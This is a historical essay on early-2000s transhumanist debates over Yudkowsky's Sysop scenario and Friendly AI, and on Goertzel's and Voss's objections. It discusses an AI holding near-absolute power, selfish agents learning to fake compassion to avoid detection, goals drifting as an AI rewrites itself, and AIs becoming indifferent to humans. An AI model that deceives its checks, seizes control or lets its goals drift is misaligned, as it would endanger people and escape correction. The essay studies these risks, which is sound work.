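In *Sysop vs. Liberty*, Gordon Worley (2001) objected to an AI, the Sysop, that would keep order. Worley expected to own nanobots and use them to build computronium, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, but expected the Sysop to forbid some uses. Worley blamed most of history's problems on people who tried to control resources that weren't theirs, and thought that anarchy would work even better among superintelligences. Worley saw a choice between living free at the risk of destruction and living safely in a cage, and preferred freedom.

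People who believe in property rights see control over property as the right itself, so the challenge excluded the main complaint. However, few libertarians think owning a gun includes a right to shoot the neighbours. Worley was also choosing for other people, because a hostile superintelligence would kill even those who preferred the cage.

Justin Corwin did give a concrete example, which was simulating some minds of about human intelligence to study a point in game theory. Most of them would get hurt, and at the end he would delete them all to reclaim the matter. Yudkowsky asked how Corwin would like to discover that he was himself a simulated mind with no rights, and said Corwin would have to run a coarser simulation that didn't create any citizens. Yudkowsky's reply gives a good moral reason for the rule, but it leaves Samantha Atkins's question about rights open, because somebody still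 has to decide which simulated minds count as citizens.

Corwin also asked why he couldn't leave. Yudkowsky replied that Corwin would have to build his starship from matter in the Solar System, all of which would be "SysopMatter", and that anything he built at the other end would be SysopMatter too. Corwin wouldn't notice, Yudkowsky said, until he tried to torture somebody. Rebels would therefore get error messages instead of prison sentences. They could otherwise live as they liked, but they could never escape the rules.

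### A ruler that must stay reliable for ever

Jim Fehlinger answered the challenge the same day with a reason to be nervous. He reasoned that the Sysop would have to outthink any group of its clients, or they could conspire against it. Because the clients would want to become more intelligent and more numerous, it would have to keep improving itself, perhaps forever, and over that time it might change in a way nobody had foreseen. It would also be more rigid than its clients, because they could change their way of life while it had to keep protecting them. Fehlinger asked whether a person could split off a separate universe and leave the Sysop behind, whether a friend could come too, and whether all the clients could agree to abandon it.

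Yudkowsky replied two hours later that nobody would program the Sysop to keep its job. It would be a Friendly superintelligence that had decided that acting as Sysop was the best way to be Friendly, and it could change its mind if the arrangement failed. In a catastrophe large enough to break the system, which he considered totally implausible, people could leave in a lifeboat without any SysopMatter. He wrote that torture and child abuse might then return to the universe, but that the alternative would have been extinction.

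This addresses Fehlinger's worry about rigidity, but not his worry about unforeseen change. If the Sysop's goals drifted, it might not give up its role. To prevent this, Yudkowsky was relying on the self-correcting design he had described to Gingell.

### Sandberg's enlightened despots

In August 2001 the subject came up again in a thread about stem cells. A member posting as Reason argued that a libertarian society can't exist, because somebody has to coerce people who try to set up a different kind. Brian Atkins suggested that a Sysop might resolve the paradox. Leitl said he preferred the Santa scenario, with reindeer and elves. Atkins didn't want to spend his life guarding against everyone who couldn't be trusted with nanotechnology, and he asked what stable outcome there was besides a Sysop or total death.

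On 3 August Anders Sandberg replied that "stable states are dead states". He suggested that society could instead remain in what physicists call a self-organised critical state. The standard example is a sandpile that grows until each new grain may cause a slide, usually a small one. In Sandberg's version, disasters still happen, but people develop countermeasures and the system keeps changing. He admitted that this picture was messy and hard to analyse.

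Sandberg then argued that nobody could make the alternative safe, because there are probably threats that no finite amount of computation can identify as dangerous or harmless. He called this a Gödel-like trap, after the logician who proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. A Sysop would have to either confine people to technologies and ways of life that it knew were safe, which goes against the transhumanist hope of growth without limits, or let some undetectable dangers through.

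Confinement might itself be dangerous. While searching for threats, the Sysop could run into one it couldn't handle. Everyone could then die together if they depended on it as their only protector, whereas some might have survived if people had been free to spread out and live in different ways.

Sandberg's other main argument was about information. He wrote that enlightened despots make bad rulers "because they cannot exist", since they would need to know everybody's preferences accurately and no human can. He argued that an AI wouldn't solve this problem, because it would have to handle about as much information as the whole of society. That would make it a large part of society, so it would have to analyse its own activity too. Whenever another part of society became more complex, the AI would have to grow to stay ahead. It would either have to limit everyone's growth or leave society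 inside a system that spends most of its resources watching itself.

This closely resembles the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument against central planning. Hayek argued that knowledge about what people want and can do is scattered among millions of them, and that no planner could collect it all in time to use it. Sandberg didn't mention Hayek or any other economist. He said that an article in *Extropy* on "nanarchy", law enforcement by nanomachines, had already discussed much of this.

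The comparison with planning is only partly fair to the Sysop, which was supposed to forbid a few things and help with the rest, not decide what everybody gets. Yudkowsky had told Leitl in September 2000 that he wasn't asking it to create the best possible world. The Sysop would need to know whether people had consented to what was happening to them, but it could often ask them. Sandberg's point about growth is stronger, because even an AI that enforces a single rule has to keep up with the people it protects.

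Brian Atkins answered Sandberg point by point seven hours later. He compared the Sysop to the US Constitution, which prevents certain things from happening but doesn't limit what people build on top of it. He thought the Sysop could find out what anything did by simulating it, unless the thing was bigger than the Sysop itself. It would have to examine each new thing only once, because it could store the result as a "recipe". It could also send copies of itself to different places. He expected its cost to be steady, like the cost of electricity or government.

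Simulation doesn't solve the problem Sandberg described, because running a program shows only what it has done so far. But a Sysop might not need to solve it. Real operating systems check each request and refuse the illegal ones, without predicting what a program will eventually do, and Yudkowsky's story of the laser works the same way. Checking each request would stop a murder, but it would be less useful against a threat in which every step looked harmless until it was too late.

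The stored recipes help if people mostly repeat themselves, but Sandberg was describing a society that keeps producing new things. Atkins also said that the Sysop only needed to be as intelligent as the most complex individual, whereas Fehlinger had argued that it must outthink any group. Leitl later made a similar objection about the resources needed: even short-term decisions would require detailed models of many people. In May 2002 Yudkowsky replied, "Show me the numbers." Leitl hadn't given any, and neither had Atkins when he compared the Sysop to electricity.

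Atkins said that if the Sysop met a danger it couldn't handle, it would warn everyone it could. A warning wouldn't save people who had nowhere to go. But he had a good objection to Sandberg's sandpile argument. He wrote that humanity's survival of nuclear weapons so far doesn't mean it would survive if six billion individuals had far greater powers. A society can learn from a disaster only if someone survives it, and Sandberg gave no reason why the largest slide would leave survivors. Sandberg did question whether any technology was so instantly and thoroughly devastating, and whether the only way to handle it was to keep it in as few hands as possible. Atkins replied that he would mind even a small catastrophe that killed 100,000 people, and that the burden of proof was as much on Sandberg as on him.

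Sandberg, More and Yudkowsky debated again online in January 2026, joined by the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes one proposal from the debate as a "technological immune system", in which people build defences such as vaccines instead of seeking total control. Sandberg had suggested something similar in 2001.

### Absolute enforcement and the June 2002 thread

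In June 2002, Leitl made the most sweeping objection, in a thread called "fluffy funny or hungry beaver?" He accused Yudkowsky's group of planning to write its own idea of consensus into an AI and enforce it through a "despot proxy". Yudkowsky replied that any personal influence over humanity's entire future was undue influence, and that he designed Friendly AI to avoid it. He said the AI would learn how its programmers made moral judgements, including how they recognised their own mistakes, rather than just copy their conclusions. If Leitl was saner than Yudkowsky, the AI would have no reason to listen to Yudkowsky over him.

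This didn't satisfy Leitl, because he objected to the enforcement, not the exact rules. "Absolute control and absolute enforcement is intrinsically evil," he wrote, whatever the nature of the deity in charge. He thought moral consensus has to adapt, and that enforcing it rigidly would lead to stagnation. He preferred to let people enforce a consensus among themselves, since none of them is omnipotent.

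Yudkowsky asked whether the laws of physics were intrinsically evil. He saw no moral difference between giving a gunman an error message and threatening him with life in prison, except that the error message works better and causes less fear and pain. Society already outlaws slavery imperfectly, and he asked why it would be evil to outlaw it effectively. He agreed with Leitl that it would be entirely evil for the Sysop to alter people's plans before they could act, so that it eliminated even "thoughtcrime".

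Yudkowsky's example of slavery works well against the claim that all absolute enforcement is evil, but his comparison with physics is weaker. Somebody or something would have to choose the Sysop's rules, unlike the law of gravity, and might choose badly. People can break a bad human law, and sometimes they get rid of it that way. Under perfect enforcement they could only argue against a bad rule, and they would need the Sysop to listen. Leitl's objection is more convincing as a warning about mistakes than as a claim about intrinsic evil.

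Leitl also claimed that nobody should build a self-improving AI. He didn't trust Yudkowsky to do it, "nor do I trust anybody who goes on two legs with this". Yudkowsky told him to turn the problem over to a Friendly AI, but this doesn't help, because people would have to build that AI first. Yudkowsky's better reply was to ask Leitl for an alternative. Leitl still wanted to hold AI back until people had uploaded, but he admitted he had no specific scenario. Yudkowsky added, much as More had argued against Joy, that attempts to slow research would stop non-profits before companies, companies before armies, and democracies before rogue states.

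Leitl was still willing to use force. He would have shut down any AI that was about to take off, with high explosives if necessary, and sent the Turing Police after its makers. He could say, however, that such police would be fallible and that people could resist them. Hal Finney thought both men were wrong to assume that significant progress towards AI was near, and cited the "massively failing" Cyc project.

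### A prediction or a plan

Yudkowsky had tried to end the argument six months earlier. In December 2001 Robert Bradbury contrasted a future where everyone could evolve as fast as they chose with one where they depended on an "overlord" to grant favours. Yudkowsky replied in capital letters that the Sysop scenario had nothing to do with the Singularity, the Singularity Institute or Friendly AI. He called it one possible outcome, given certain assumptions. He blamed the confusion on an instinct to see any powerful mind as a tribal chief, and wrote, "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked."

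Damien Broderick had suggested renaming the Sysop "Custodian" or "Steward", though he found the idea rather offensive under any name. In a message that he forwarded to the Extropians the same morning, Yudkowsky objected that these words assumed a human kind of authority. He thought that a version by Worley, the critic of the previous March, in which an unconscious process enforced the rules, would frighten people less but was less plausible. He described the Sysop as "a *prediction*, not a *decision*", since the first Friendly superintelligence would decide whether anyone needed one. He had found it worth discussing only because it showed that the danger of war between superhuman minds had at least one conceivable answer.

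Friendly AI is logically separable from the Sysop. *Creating Friendly AI* treats the Sysop as a subgoal, which a Friendly AI would pursue only if it expected good results. If Sandberg was right that a Sysop would make people less safe, a Friendly AI that understood his argument wouldn't become one. A Friendly AI might also be no more intelligent than a person and have an ordinary job. Critics who treated the two ideas as the same were therefore mistaken, because someone can reject the Sysop and still want designers to give AIs good goals.

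The defence is less accurate as history. In March 2000 Yudkowsky wanted to develop a Sysop as fast as possible and deploy it immediately, and in September he was still "proposing" to build one. By March 2001 he was calling it a prediction, but critics who remembered his earlier messages had good reason to think it was a plan. Brian Atkins told Sandberg in August 2001 that the institute had removed nearly all references to the Sysop from its website months earlier and now used the term "Transition Guide". But *Creating Friendly AI*, which the institute had released in June, still said that the Transition Guide would probably create a Sysop.

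The separation also does little to answer the objections about power. Yudkowsky wrote that the first superhuman AI would have nearly absolute physical power within its reach, whatever it decided to do with that power. Den Otter's fear of a glitch and Leitl's distrust of the builders apply to any such AI, even one that never becomes a Sysop. On SL4 in December 2001, Brian Atkins told another member, Jeff Bone, that an AI that stayed Friendly wouldn't choose to become something that was "not worth the risks". Bone found this tautological, though he called the institute's project the best shot available and said he was rooting for it.

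In June 2002 Yudkowsky told Leitl that human-level intelligences shouldn't decide whether a single AI would be in charge of the future. Leitl answered that building an entity to make that decision is certainly a decision. Yudkowsky agreed, but said it was not one in which he exerted undue influence, a claim that would be true only if his design for Friendly AI worked.

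## 2000 to 2004: How the AGI builders Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss responded

Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss each ran a company that aimed to build a general AI, so they had a practical interest in whether Yudkowsky's design for Friendly AI would work. Goertzel admired Yudkowsky's analysis but doubted that an AI would keep its goals after rewriting itself many times. Voss came to believe that a rational machine would behave well without much special design.

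### Webmind and its selfish agents

Goertzel's résumé listed eight years as a professor, in departments of mathematics, computer science and psychology, and four as an executive in AI software. His company, Webmind, aimed to fill the internet with software agents, also called Webminds, that would answer people's questions and pay one another for good information. A commenter in the online discussion *Advice for AI makers*, summarising an article about the project, says that Webmind had as many as 130 employees. According to the article, the AI was almost complete when the dot-com bubble burst and the company ran out of money.

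Webmind's staff discussed the morality of their agents on the company's technical mailing list, alongside bug reports and newcomers' programming questions. In October 2000 someone on SL4 asked Goertzel whether he worried about runaway AI. Goertzel replied that he wasn't very worried about an AI becoming evil through its own motives. He reasoned that an AI on the internet wouldn't grow up among predators and prey, and that it would succeed by being useful to people. He was more worried about evil humans using AI.

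Goertzel attached an excerpt from his forthcoming book, *Creating Internet Intelligence*, which was less reassuring. To give a Webmind compassion, programmers would make its happiness rise whenever it sensed that others were happy. Compassionate agents would share resources and give each other their best answers, and Goertzel reported that simulations supported his hunch that this made the community more intelligent. But if somebody adds one selfish agent, he wrote, it gains an advantage over all the others and "will in effect be able to make itself king". Other people notice this advantage and add more selfish agents, until the compassionate society dissolves.

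Goertzel considered having a global authority admit only compassionate agents, but thought this would never work because nobody owns the internet. Compassionate agents could instead refuse to deal with selfish ones, even when a deal would benefit them in the short term. They would then have to recognise selfishness from the outside, and selfish agents would learn to fake the signs of compassion. More intelligence wouldn't help, because it would improve the faking as much as the detection. Goertzel's main hope was that Webminds could rewire themselves, whereas people are stuck with what evolution gave them. But an agent could also use that ability to become less kind, and by his own account selfishness is advantageous.

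Later that month, Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he and Goertzel had been trading comments on Friendly AI. He thought Goertzel was imagining an AI that slowly became more intelligent and still took part in a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to convince him that a very rapid rise in intelligence was more likely, or at least that it made sense to overdesign for one.

### The ninety-ninth generation

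*Creating Friendly AI*, which Yudkowsky released in June 2001, opened with an endorsement from Goertzel, who called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". But in January, after reading part of a draft, Goertzel had told Yudkowsky that AIs might well end up indifferent to people. He could sincerely hold both views, because he accepted Yudkowsky's explanation of why an AI needn't share human vices but doubted that an AI that started out friendly would stay that way. The draft he had read only briefly summarised the mechanism for keeping it friendly.

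Goertzel (2001) posted his side of the exchange on his weblog, *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*, on 28 January, quoting Yudkowsky's replies. He agreed that AIs would probably be much healthier mentally than humans, because they wouldn't have to fight for mates, would understand the causes of their own behaviour, and could remove anything in their own minds that they found objectionable. But he didn't think this meant they would stay friendly.

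He began with what AIs would find interesting, and expected most of them to prefer the company of other AIs, just as most people prefer the company of other people to that of animals or computers. An AI would want to succeed in the social network it cared about, and being friendly to humans might end up as "number 5,347" on its list of priorities, even if it never developed any wish to kill people.

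Like Leitl, Goertzel expected AIs to evolve as their copies competed for limited computing power. Yudkowsky asked why a Friendly AI would want to copy itself, and why it would let its offspring's goals change.

In answer, Goertzel imagined an AI that thinks of a change that might make it smarter. It can't predict all the effects and doesn't want to damage its own mind, so it tests the change on a clone. An AI's wish to improve itself would thus lead it to make varied copies. These would compete for hardware even if they felt no enmity. They might serve rival companies, or they might all want to create as much knowledge as possible but disagree about how. This competition is milder than Leitl's picture of copies crowding each other out, and Goertzel told Yudkowsky that he didn't have a vicious struggle in mind.

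Goertzel then argued that it wouldn't much matter how friendly the first AIs were. In his experiments with genetic algorithms, a kind of evolutionary algorithm, he had found the starting point fairly irrelevant. Populations moved towards states with large "basins of attraction", meaning states that a wide range of starting points lead to. He argued that if indifference to humans has a larger basin than friendliness, random change will soon make indifference dominant.

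A simple model, with numbers that are not Goertzel's, shows how the starting point can stop mattering. Suppose that every AI is either Friendly or indifferent, and that in each generation 2% of the Friendly ones turn indifferent while 0.5% of the indifferent ones turn Friendly. If *F* is the Friendly share, the next generation's share is 0.98 × *F* + 0.005 × (1 − *F*). The share stops changing at 20%, where losses equal gains (0.02 × *F* = 0.005 × (1 − *F*)). It tends to 20% whether the population starts entirely Friendly or entirely indifferent, and after 99 generations it is about 27% in the first case and 18% in the second.

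Yudkowsky answered, in effect, that designers can hold the 2% near zero. He told Goertzel to work out how to direct the evolution, so that the first AIs able to copy themselves without human help would deliberately make their offspring Friendly. If only 0.01% of Friendly AIs turned indifferent in each generation, and the other rate stayed the same, about 99% of an all-Friendly population would still be Friendly after 99 generations, and the share would never fall below 98%. Goertzel strongly suspected that the first such AIs would want Friendly offspring, but he doubted that the ninety-ninth generation after them still would.

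His experiments are weak evidence for that doubt, because a genetic algorithm makes random changes, whereas AI number 74 chooses its changes and can inspect the clone before releasing it. Goertzel didn't explain why a Friendly AI would release a clone that cared less about people. It might do so without noticing, though, because a clone could pass every test its parent thought of and still differ in a way that mattered only much later. The size of the basins doesn't settle the question either, since even a small basin can hold a system if the disturbances are small enough. Here the disturbances are the variations that the AIs fail to detect, and neither man had an estimate of how large those would be.

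Goertzel was also less alarmed than Yudkowsky by the outcome he predicted. A few days earlier, an SL4 member had told him that he was really talking about the end of the human race. Goertzel replied that this wasn't necessarily so, since the arrival of humans hadn't ended the other primates. He said that the things he valued most in humanity, such as love, compassion and creativity, weren't tied to the human form, and that he didn't see "human-ness itself as a virtue". The primate precedent isn't reassuring, because people have brought many of those species close to extinction without disliking them.

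### Friendliness inside Novamente

After Webmind, Goertzel and several colleagues designed a new system called Novamente. Yudkowsky asked him to explain how its goals worked, and on 8 March 2002 Goertzel sent SL4 *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel, 2002), which contained a rough draft of a section on Friendly AI from a book about the system.

Novamente represented knowledge as a network of nodes joined by links. Goals were nodes too, and they had no built-in ranking, whereas Yudkowsky wanted Friendliness at the top and every other goal below it. Goertzel thought Novamente's programmers could get much the same effect by constantly feeding activation to a node called MaximizeFriendliness, so that the system pursued it avidly. They would also encourage links that represented other goals as subgoals of this one. A goal such as answering a user's question would then count as one way of being Friendly.

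Goertzel therefore saw no great difficulty in installing the goal. He called Yudkowsky's worry about an uncontrollable AI "very reasonable" and restated Yudkowsky's solution fairly: an AI whose chief goal is Friendliness will modify itself to be more Friendly, so the modifications will probably be Friendly. But he thought this solution had a major weak point. If the AI makes a small mistake while rewriting itself and becomes slightly worse at judging what is Friendly, it will use this worse judgement to plan and check its next rewrite. Goertzel considered such a mistake almost inevitable, and asked how likely it was that one mistake would lead to another until little Friendliness remained.

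This argument is better than the one about basins of attraction because careful checking no longer solves the problem. An AI can catch a defective clone only if its own idea of Friendliness is sound, and in this case that idea itself has changed.

Goertzel thought that the same thing could happen without any mistake. A programmer might try to prevent it by giving the AI another goal, never to let its concept of Friendliness change substantially. Goertzel expected this to be extremely hard, because every concept in a mind gets its meaning from its relations to all the others. In Novamente, the meaning of Friendliness would depend on a huge number of nodes and links, and any major rewrite would change many of them. The Friendliness node itself might look the same afterwards but mean something else. Similarly, a club's rule to admit "all adults of good character" can change in meaning over a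 century without being amended, because its members' ideas of adulthood and good character change.

How much this matters depends on how the risk changes as the AI improves. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of destroying Friendliness (again, the figures are only illustrative), the chance that Friendliness survives 99 rewrites is about 37% (0.99^99), and it approaches zero as the rewrites continue. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves with each rewrite, because a more intelligent AI makes fewer mistakes, the risks add up to only about 2%, and Friendliness has about a 98% chance of surviving indefinitely. If the risk falls more slowly, to 1/2 of 1% at the second rewrite, 1/3 of 1% at the third and so on, the chance of surviving 99 rewrites is still about 95%.

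The two men disagreed about which of these cases was realistic. As Goertzel understood him, Yudkowsky expected an AI to be nearly free of the relevant errors by the time it was capable of sophisticated self-modification. Goertzel's intuition was "not so clear on this point". The compounding mistakes he described would be worse than a constant 1%, since each mistake would make the next more likely. He allowed that a superhuman AI might invent a way to keep its concepts fixed, but perhaps only after its idea of Friendliness had drifted from its makers'.

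Yudkowsky had the opposite worry. In February 2002 he wrote on the Extropians list that, without additional design work, he feared an AI's goals would be "automatically, eternally, and absolutely stable", even when they were stupid or wrong. An AI judges any proposed change by its present goals, and nearly every change to those goals looks bad by that standard. This was one reason he wanted the AI to treat its goals as hypotheses.

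This argument covers only changes that the AI evaluates as changes to its goals. Goertzel had described a different case, in which a goal's meaning changes as a side effect of something else. Yudkowsky's remedy helps with that case, because an AI that keeps comparing its idea of Friendliness with evidence from people can correct a mistake made several versions ago, as long as each new version still understands the evidence well enough to see the mistake.

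Goertzel proposed a similar remedy. People who talk regularly tend to keep the same definitions of concepts, so he thought that regular contact with Friendly humans might be the only way to keep Novamente's idea of Friendliness close to a human one. He added that this was no "demonstrable panacea". The remedy seems fragile given his prediction the previous year that AIs would come to prefer one another's company, which would reduce their contact with humans when they most needed it.

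### Weather systems and minds

The argument continued on SL4 that spring. In a message Yudkowsky quoted on 3 May, Goertzel compared goal systems to the weather. He said people used to rely on informal arguments about the stability of weather systems, until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known in the 1970s. Even knowing that chaos is present, he said, scientists can't predict in detail how stable a given system will be. He thought everybody's intuitions about self-modifying AIs, evidently including his own, were very likely wrong. He suspected that the real study of goal systems would begin when researchers had AIs of about "chimp intelligence" to experiment with.

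Yudkowsky thought the comparison left out what mattered, which was that a Friendly AI would be a mind that made choices. Anyone who saw its self-improvement as random drift would overlook the forces that made it more than that. He thought that if the designers succeeded, an observer would see a mind that understood philosophy and was trying to improve itself, and that the designers would have failed completely if the observer saw only a complicated system following its dynamics.

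A mind that can choose is still subject to the dynamics of a complicated physical system. The human brain is one such system, and people who choose carefully still change their values. But Goertzel's comparison doesn't show that goals will drift. A thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady, even though nobody can predict the air currents, because it measures the temperature and corrects it. Yudkowsky was proposing something like a thermostat for goals, and Goertzel had argued in March that such a system might have to rewrite the part of itself that does the measuring.

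Yudkowsky admitted that he had trouble explaining his design. Comparing a Friendly AI to a person with a personal philosophy gave people a better idea of the result, but it encouraged them to expect human behaviour that designers would have to create from nothing. He concluded that a Friendly AI reasoning about morality had no suitable metaphor except itself, which may be true but gave other builders very little to test.

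### Abstract values at the top

In *Thoughts on AI Morality*, published the same month, Goertzel (2002) proposed an alternative design. He expressed more attachment to humanity than he had in January 2001. He wanted AGIs to place great value on human beings, and hoped the Earth wouldn't fill up with AGIs that felt about people as people feel about cows and sheep. He also found a hard takeoff plausible, which he thought added some urgency, though he noted that those who expected one disagreed on whether it would take minutes or years.

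Goertzel distinguished basic values from derived ones. Nearly all human cultures value human life, but they derive very different rules from it, as disputes over abortion and capital punishment show. He argued that if cultures that share the same biology differ this much, it would be foolish to expect an AGI to arrive at the moral rules of the modern West by itself. Simply programming the rules in wouldn't work either, since the AGI might delete them or reinterpret their terms.

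Goertzel based his own proposal on his theory that minds have a "dual network" structure. Part of this structure is a hierarchy in which more abstract concepts tend to control more concrete ones. He thought complex systems naturally settle into this form. Yudkowsky wanted to put Friendliness to humans, which Goertzel considered a fairly concrete value, above more general ones. Goertzel expected self-modification to reverse such a hierarchy before long. He thought Yudkowsky's approach was extremely likely to fail in some such way, and believed Yudkowsky considered this fairly unlikely. He said that no existing theory could settle the matter, and that the dual network was itself only a hypothesis.

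Goertzel sorted the values he wanted into "Easy" and "Hard". The Easy ones were abstract enough for a programmer to define mathematically. Novamente had a component called the PleasureNode, a loose equivalent of the signals that produce pleasure in a brain. The system's simplest goal was to keep this node satisfied. The programmers wired the node to respond when the system created new patterns, held a diverse set of patterns, or preserved old patterns that had been useful.

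Hard values involve life and happiness, which a young AGI can't recognise. Nobody can program it to feel pleasure when people are happy if it has no idea what a happy person looks like. Human babies are born with a lot of circuitry for such things, including recognising faces. Once an AGI has learned the concepts for itself, its programmers may be unable to find them, because Novamente would spread each one over many nodes and links. Connecting the concepts to the PleasureNode by hand might also alter them, and Goertzel expected the system to undo such changes later.

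Goertzel therefore preferred to teach the Hard values. Teachers would directly increase the system's pleasure when it was around living things and happy people. This would work much better if the system could see and hear well enough to pick up signs of emotion. Novamente couldn't, and Goertzel had put off that work for at least a couple of years. Yudkowsky had also planned to teach Friendliness through interaction with people, and wanted to keep the AI away from the outside world until it understood. Goertzel thought it might be worth training an AI to be good to humans, but wanted to spend at least as much effort on more general lessons, such as that life is valuable.

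Part of the essay drew on experience with working programs. Goertzel thought that in theory an AGI could do without a basic value of self-preservation, because it would learn to look after itself in order to help others. But he and his colleagues had found that their early prototypes needed the goal of keeping themselves healthy. A prototype had to treat using up all its memory as bad immediately, without working out why this would be bad for the universe. The finding doesn't refute Yudkowsky's scheme, in which self-preservation is only a subgoal, since programmers could supply the subgoal ready-made.

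The proposal's main weakness is that it protects the wrong values. Goertzel thought that the Easy values were the most likely to survive, that the Hard ones had "at least a prayer", and that narrow rules such as "be good to humans" were the least likely to last. An AGI that kept only the Easy values would create and collect patterns without caring whether any people were left, which is close to the indifference he had predicted in 2001. Even if respect for life survived, it might not be enough. Goertzel pointed out that for an AGI whose basic value was life in general, valuing human life might be a derived rule, much as valuing cows is for people.

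Yudkowsky (2002), in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, replied on 6 May that Goertzel had confused two kinds of hierarchy. Concepts are ordered from general to specific, as furniture stands above chairs, while goals are ordered from supergoals to subgoals. The two orders need not match, because someone may pursue a quite abstract subgoal, such as studying accountancy, to reach a specific supergoal, such as buying a particular house.

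He added that goals tend to involve a middle level of abstraction, which psychologists call the basic level. "Chair" is a standard example, because people can picture a chair and know how to sit on one, but they can't picture furniture in general. Yudkowsky thought that much of the content of Friendliness was at this level for humans, and that an AI might develop a mind for which this was also true. He thought even very abstract goals could be stable if the AI kept getting feedback from experience and the abstractions had known connections to concrete things. The feedback could be as simple as a programmer pressing a yes or no button.

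He was right that an end need not be more abstract than the means to it, and this removes Goertzel's main reason for expecting Friendliness to lose its place as the top goal. But it does not answer the March argument, because a basic-level concept also gets its meaning from its connections, and those connections may change in a rewrite. The button works only while the programmers are there to press it and the AI still cares about their answer.

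### Voss and the rational machine

Peter Voss had thought about an AI's values earlier than most people on the lists. In August 1996 another Extropian, David Musick, wrote that humans wouldn't have much chance against advanced artificial life, and that this didn't disturb him much. In *Controlling AI*, Voss (1996) answered "I'll die trying!" He wanted AI only because it might expand his life and the lives of people dear to him, and he wouldn't give up his survival for it.

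Voss proposed two strategies. The first was to make major breakthroughs in philosophy, ethics and psychology before AI completely outsmarted people. If people understood how to choose values and motivate themselves, they would have a chance of developing an AI that shared their purposes. He expected an AI to need some preassigned goals and a basic motivator such as pain and pleasure, which reminded him of Asimov's laws. The second strategy was to develop AI as an extension of people's own minds before it became too autonomous. Either way, he thought people had to know what they were doing and not leave the design to evolution. He added that he was "definitely not a statist" and was only describing the scientific approach he preferred.

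Voss wanted the machine to have human purposes, and he wanted people to understand those purposes first. He took this position two years before Bostrom asked for built-in values, and it was closer to Friendly AI than anything Yudkowsky believed at the time.

In *Adaptive Intelligence Inc*, Voss (2001) told the Extropians on 10 December 2001 that he had started a company to develop and sell what would probably be the first effective general intelligence engine. The company's name was tentative, and a biography for the podcast *Singularity 1 on 1* calls it Adaptive AI. He was looking for investors and for bright, motivated programmers, who didn't need AI experience. He didn't mention safety, though few people would expect that in a recruitment notice.

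The following August, *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002) described the system Voss wanted to build, which would acquire a very wide range of knowledge and skills by itself and improve its own cognitive ability through self-directed learning. Voss was therefore trying to build the kind of machine that worried Yudkowsky. Podbean's *About Peter Voss* also lists an essay he wrote on the Singularity Institute's guidelines for Friendly AI.

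Voss (2006) was not very worried, because he saw little evidence that an AGI would harm people unless somebody designed it to. He didn't believe that such machines had any inherent tendency towards evil, and was much more concerned about the power of AGI in the wrong human hands. He also argued that an AGI with a mind of its own might well be benign, rational and moral, whereas one that was purely a tool would be only as good as the person using it.

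Voss was optimistic because he thought reason and morality were connected. He expected AGIs to think through the consequences of their actions better than people do, and to lack the survival instincts that often lead people to behave badly. He also expected their advice to make people more rational and more moral. Voss said he had spent quite a bit of time "a few years ago" on whether a moral system could be based on rationality, and had come to see honesty and integrity as by-products of rationality. He didn't say so himself, but he may have thought he had made some of the progress in ethics he had asked for in 1996, which would explain why he had become less worried.

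Yudkowsky agreed that an AI needn't be selfish or aggressive. But Voss's point about instincts doesn't address the AI in Yudkowsky's story of the Riemann hypothesis, which kills people without malice. Thinking through consequences wouldn't stop such an AI either, because it would foresee the deaths and carry on unless it already wanted people to live.

The claim about honesty has a similar gap. A rational person has good reason to be honest with people whose trust they will need again. Leitl had argued that a superhuman AI wouldn't need anything from people. If so, reason alone would not make it honest with them. Voss also weakened his own case, apparently without noticing, when he wrote that it would make a big difference whether his company or the military built the first AGI, since its intended purpose would presumably affect its psychology. If so, rationality doesn't determine how an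 AGI behaves, and its makers have to choose its purposes well.

Voss's fear of misuse is stronger, and Goertzel shared it. An AI that obeys everyone is dangerous in the hands of a murderer, even if its makers have kept it from forming its own goals. Friendly AI was partly an answer to this danger, because Yudkowsky wanted a machine that would refuse to harm people even when ordered to.

### Building first

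By 2003 SL4 had discussed the builders' objections many times. On 14 May, in a reply to another critic of the institute, a member named Durant Schoon summed up Yudkowsky's view as a rule that people shouldn't try to build a mind unless they had a way to ensure it could handle its own values competently. Schoon agreed with the rule and noted that Goertzel and Voss did not, but thought they might disagree only about when to work on Friendliness, not whether to. The disagreement depended on how cautious a builder wanted to be and whether danger could arise too quickly for people to correct it.

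Neither Goertzel nor Voss thought that a builder needed a complete theory of Friendliness before starting. At the end of *Thoughts on AI Morality*, Goertzel wrote that people would understand the moral issues much better once they had moderately intelligent AGIs to experiment with, and that until then any definitive claim about the right route would be "badly out of place". Voss wrote less about timing, but he too went ahead with a system that would improve itself.

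Goertzel's case for experiments is strong on questions that theory can't answer, such as drift. He and Yudkowsky had guessed opposite answers, and neither could support his guess with a calculation. Researchers with a simple self-modifying system could give it a goal, let it rewrite itself a hundred times and see whether the goal still meant the same thing.

However, an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee may be the wrong system to study, because chimpanzees can't program and the dispute was about minds able to redesign themselves. The first AI that could redesign itself well might also be the first that people couldn't stop. Researchers could alter a simpler system themselves and study how its concepts shifted, but they would still have to assume that a far more intelligent one would behave the same way.

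The speed of the takeoff would determine whether there was time for such experiments. In a message of 23 May 2003, Goertzel called disagreement over this speed the most important division in the debate. Some people thought a hard takeoff was reasonably likely, after a radical insight into AI design and a favourable run of self-improvement by one system. Others expected to approach true AI gradually. In a hard takeoff, builders might have only a theory worked out in advance to guide them. In a soft takeoff, they could learn from each system before making the next, and the theory might turn out to be about machines that nobody ever built.

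Goertzel kept working on both his AI system and its morality. In February 2004 he wrote *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel 2004), about how to manage the development of technology and society in the near future, with a section on creating "joyously growing, volition-respecting AI". Joy, growth and respect for people's choices are general values of the kind he had recommended in 2002, though respect for choice is also close to Yudkowsky's provisional definition of Friendliness.

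## 2003 to 2006: Bill Hibbard's case for regulation and learned values

Goertzel and Voss worried mainly about malicious people getting hold of an AI, while Bill Hibbard worried about ordinary companies and governments. Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who wrote software for displaying weather data in three dimensions, published the book *Super-Intelligent Machines* in 2002. He agreed with Yudkowsky that a superhuman AI could be disastrous for people, but he thought the Singularity Institute (SIAI) had ignored politics and was trying to control an AI's reasoning when it should have specified the AI's values.

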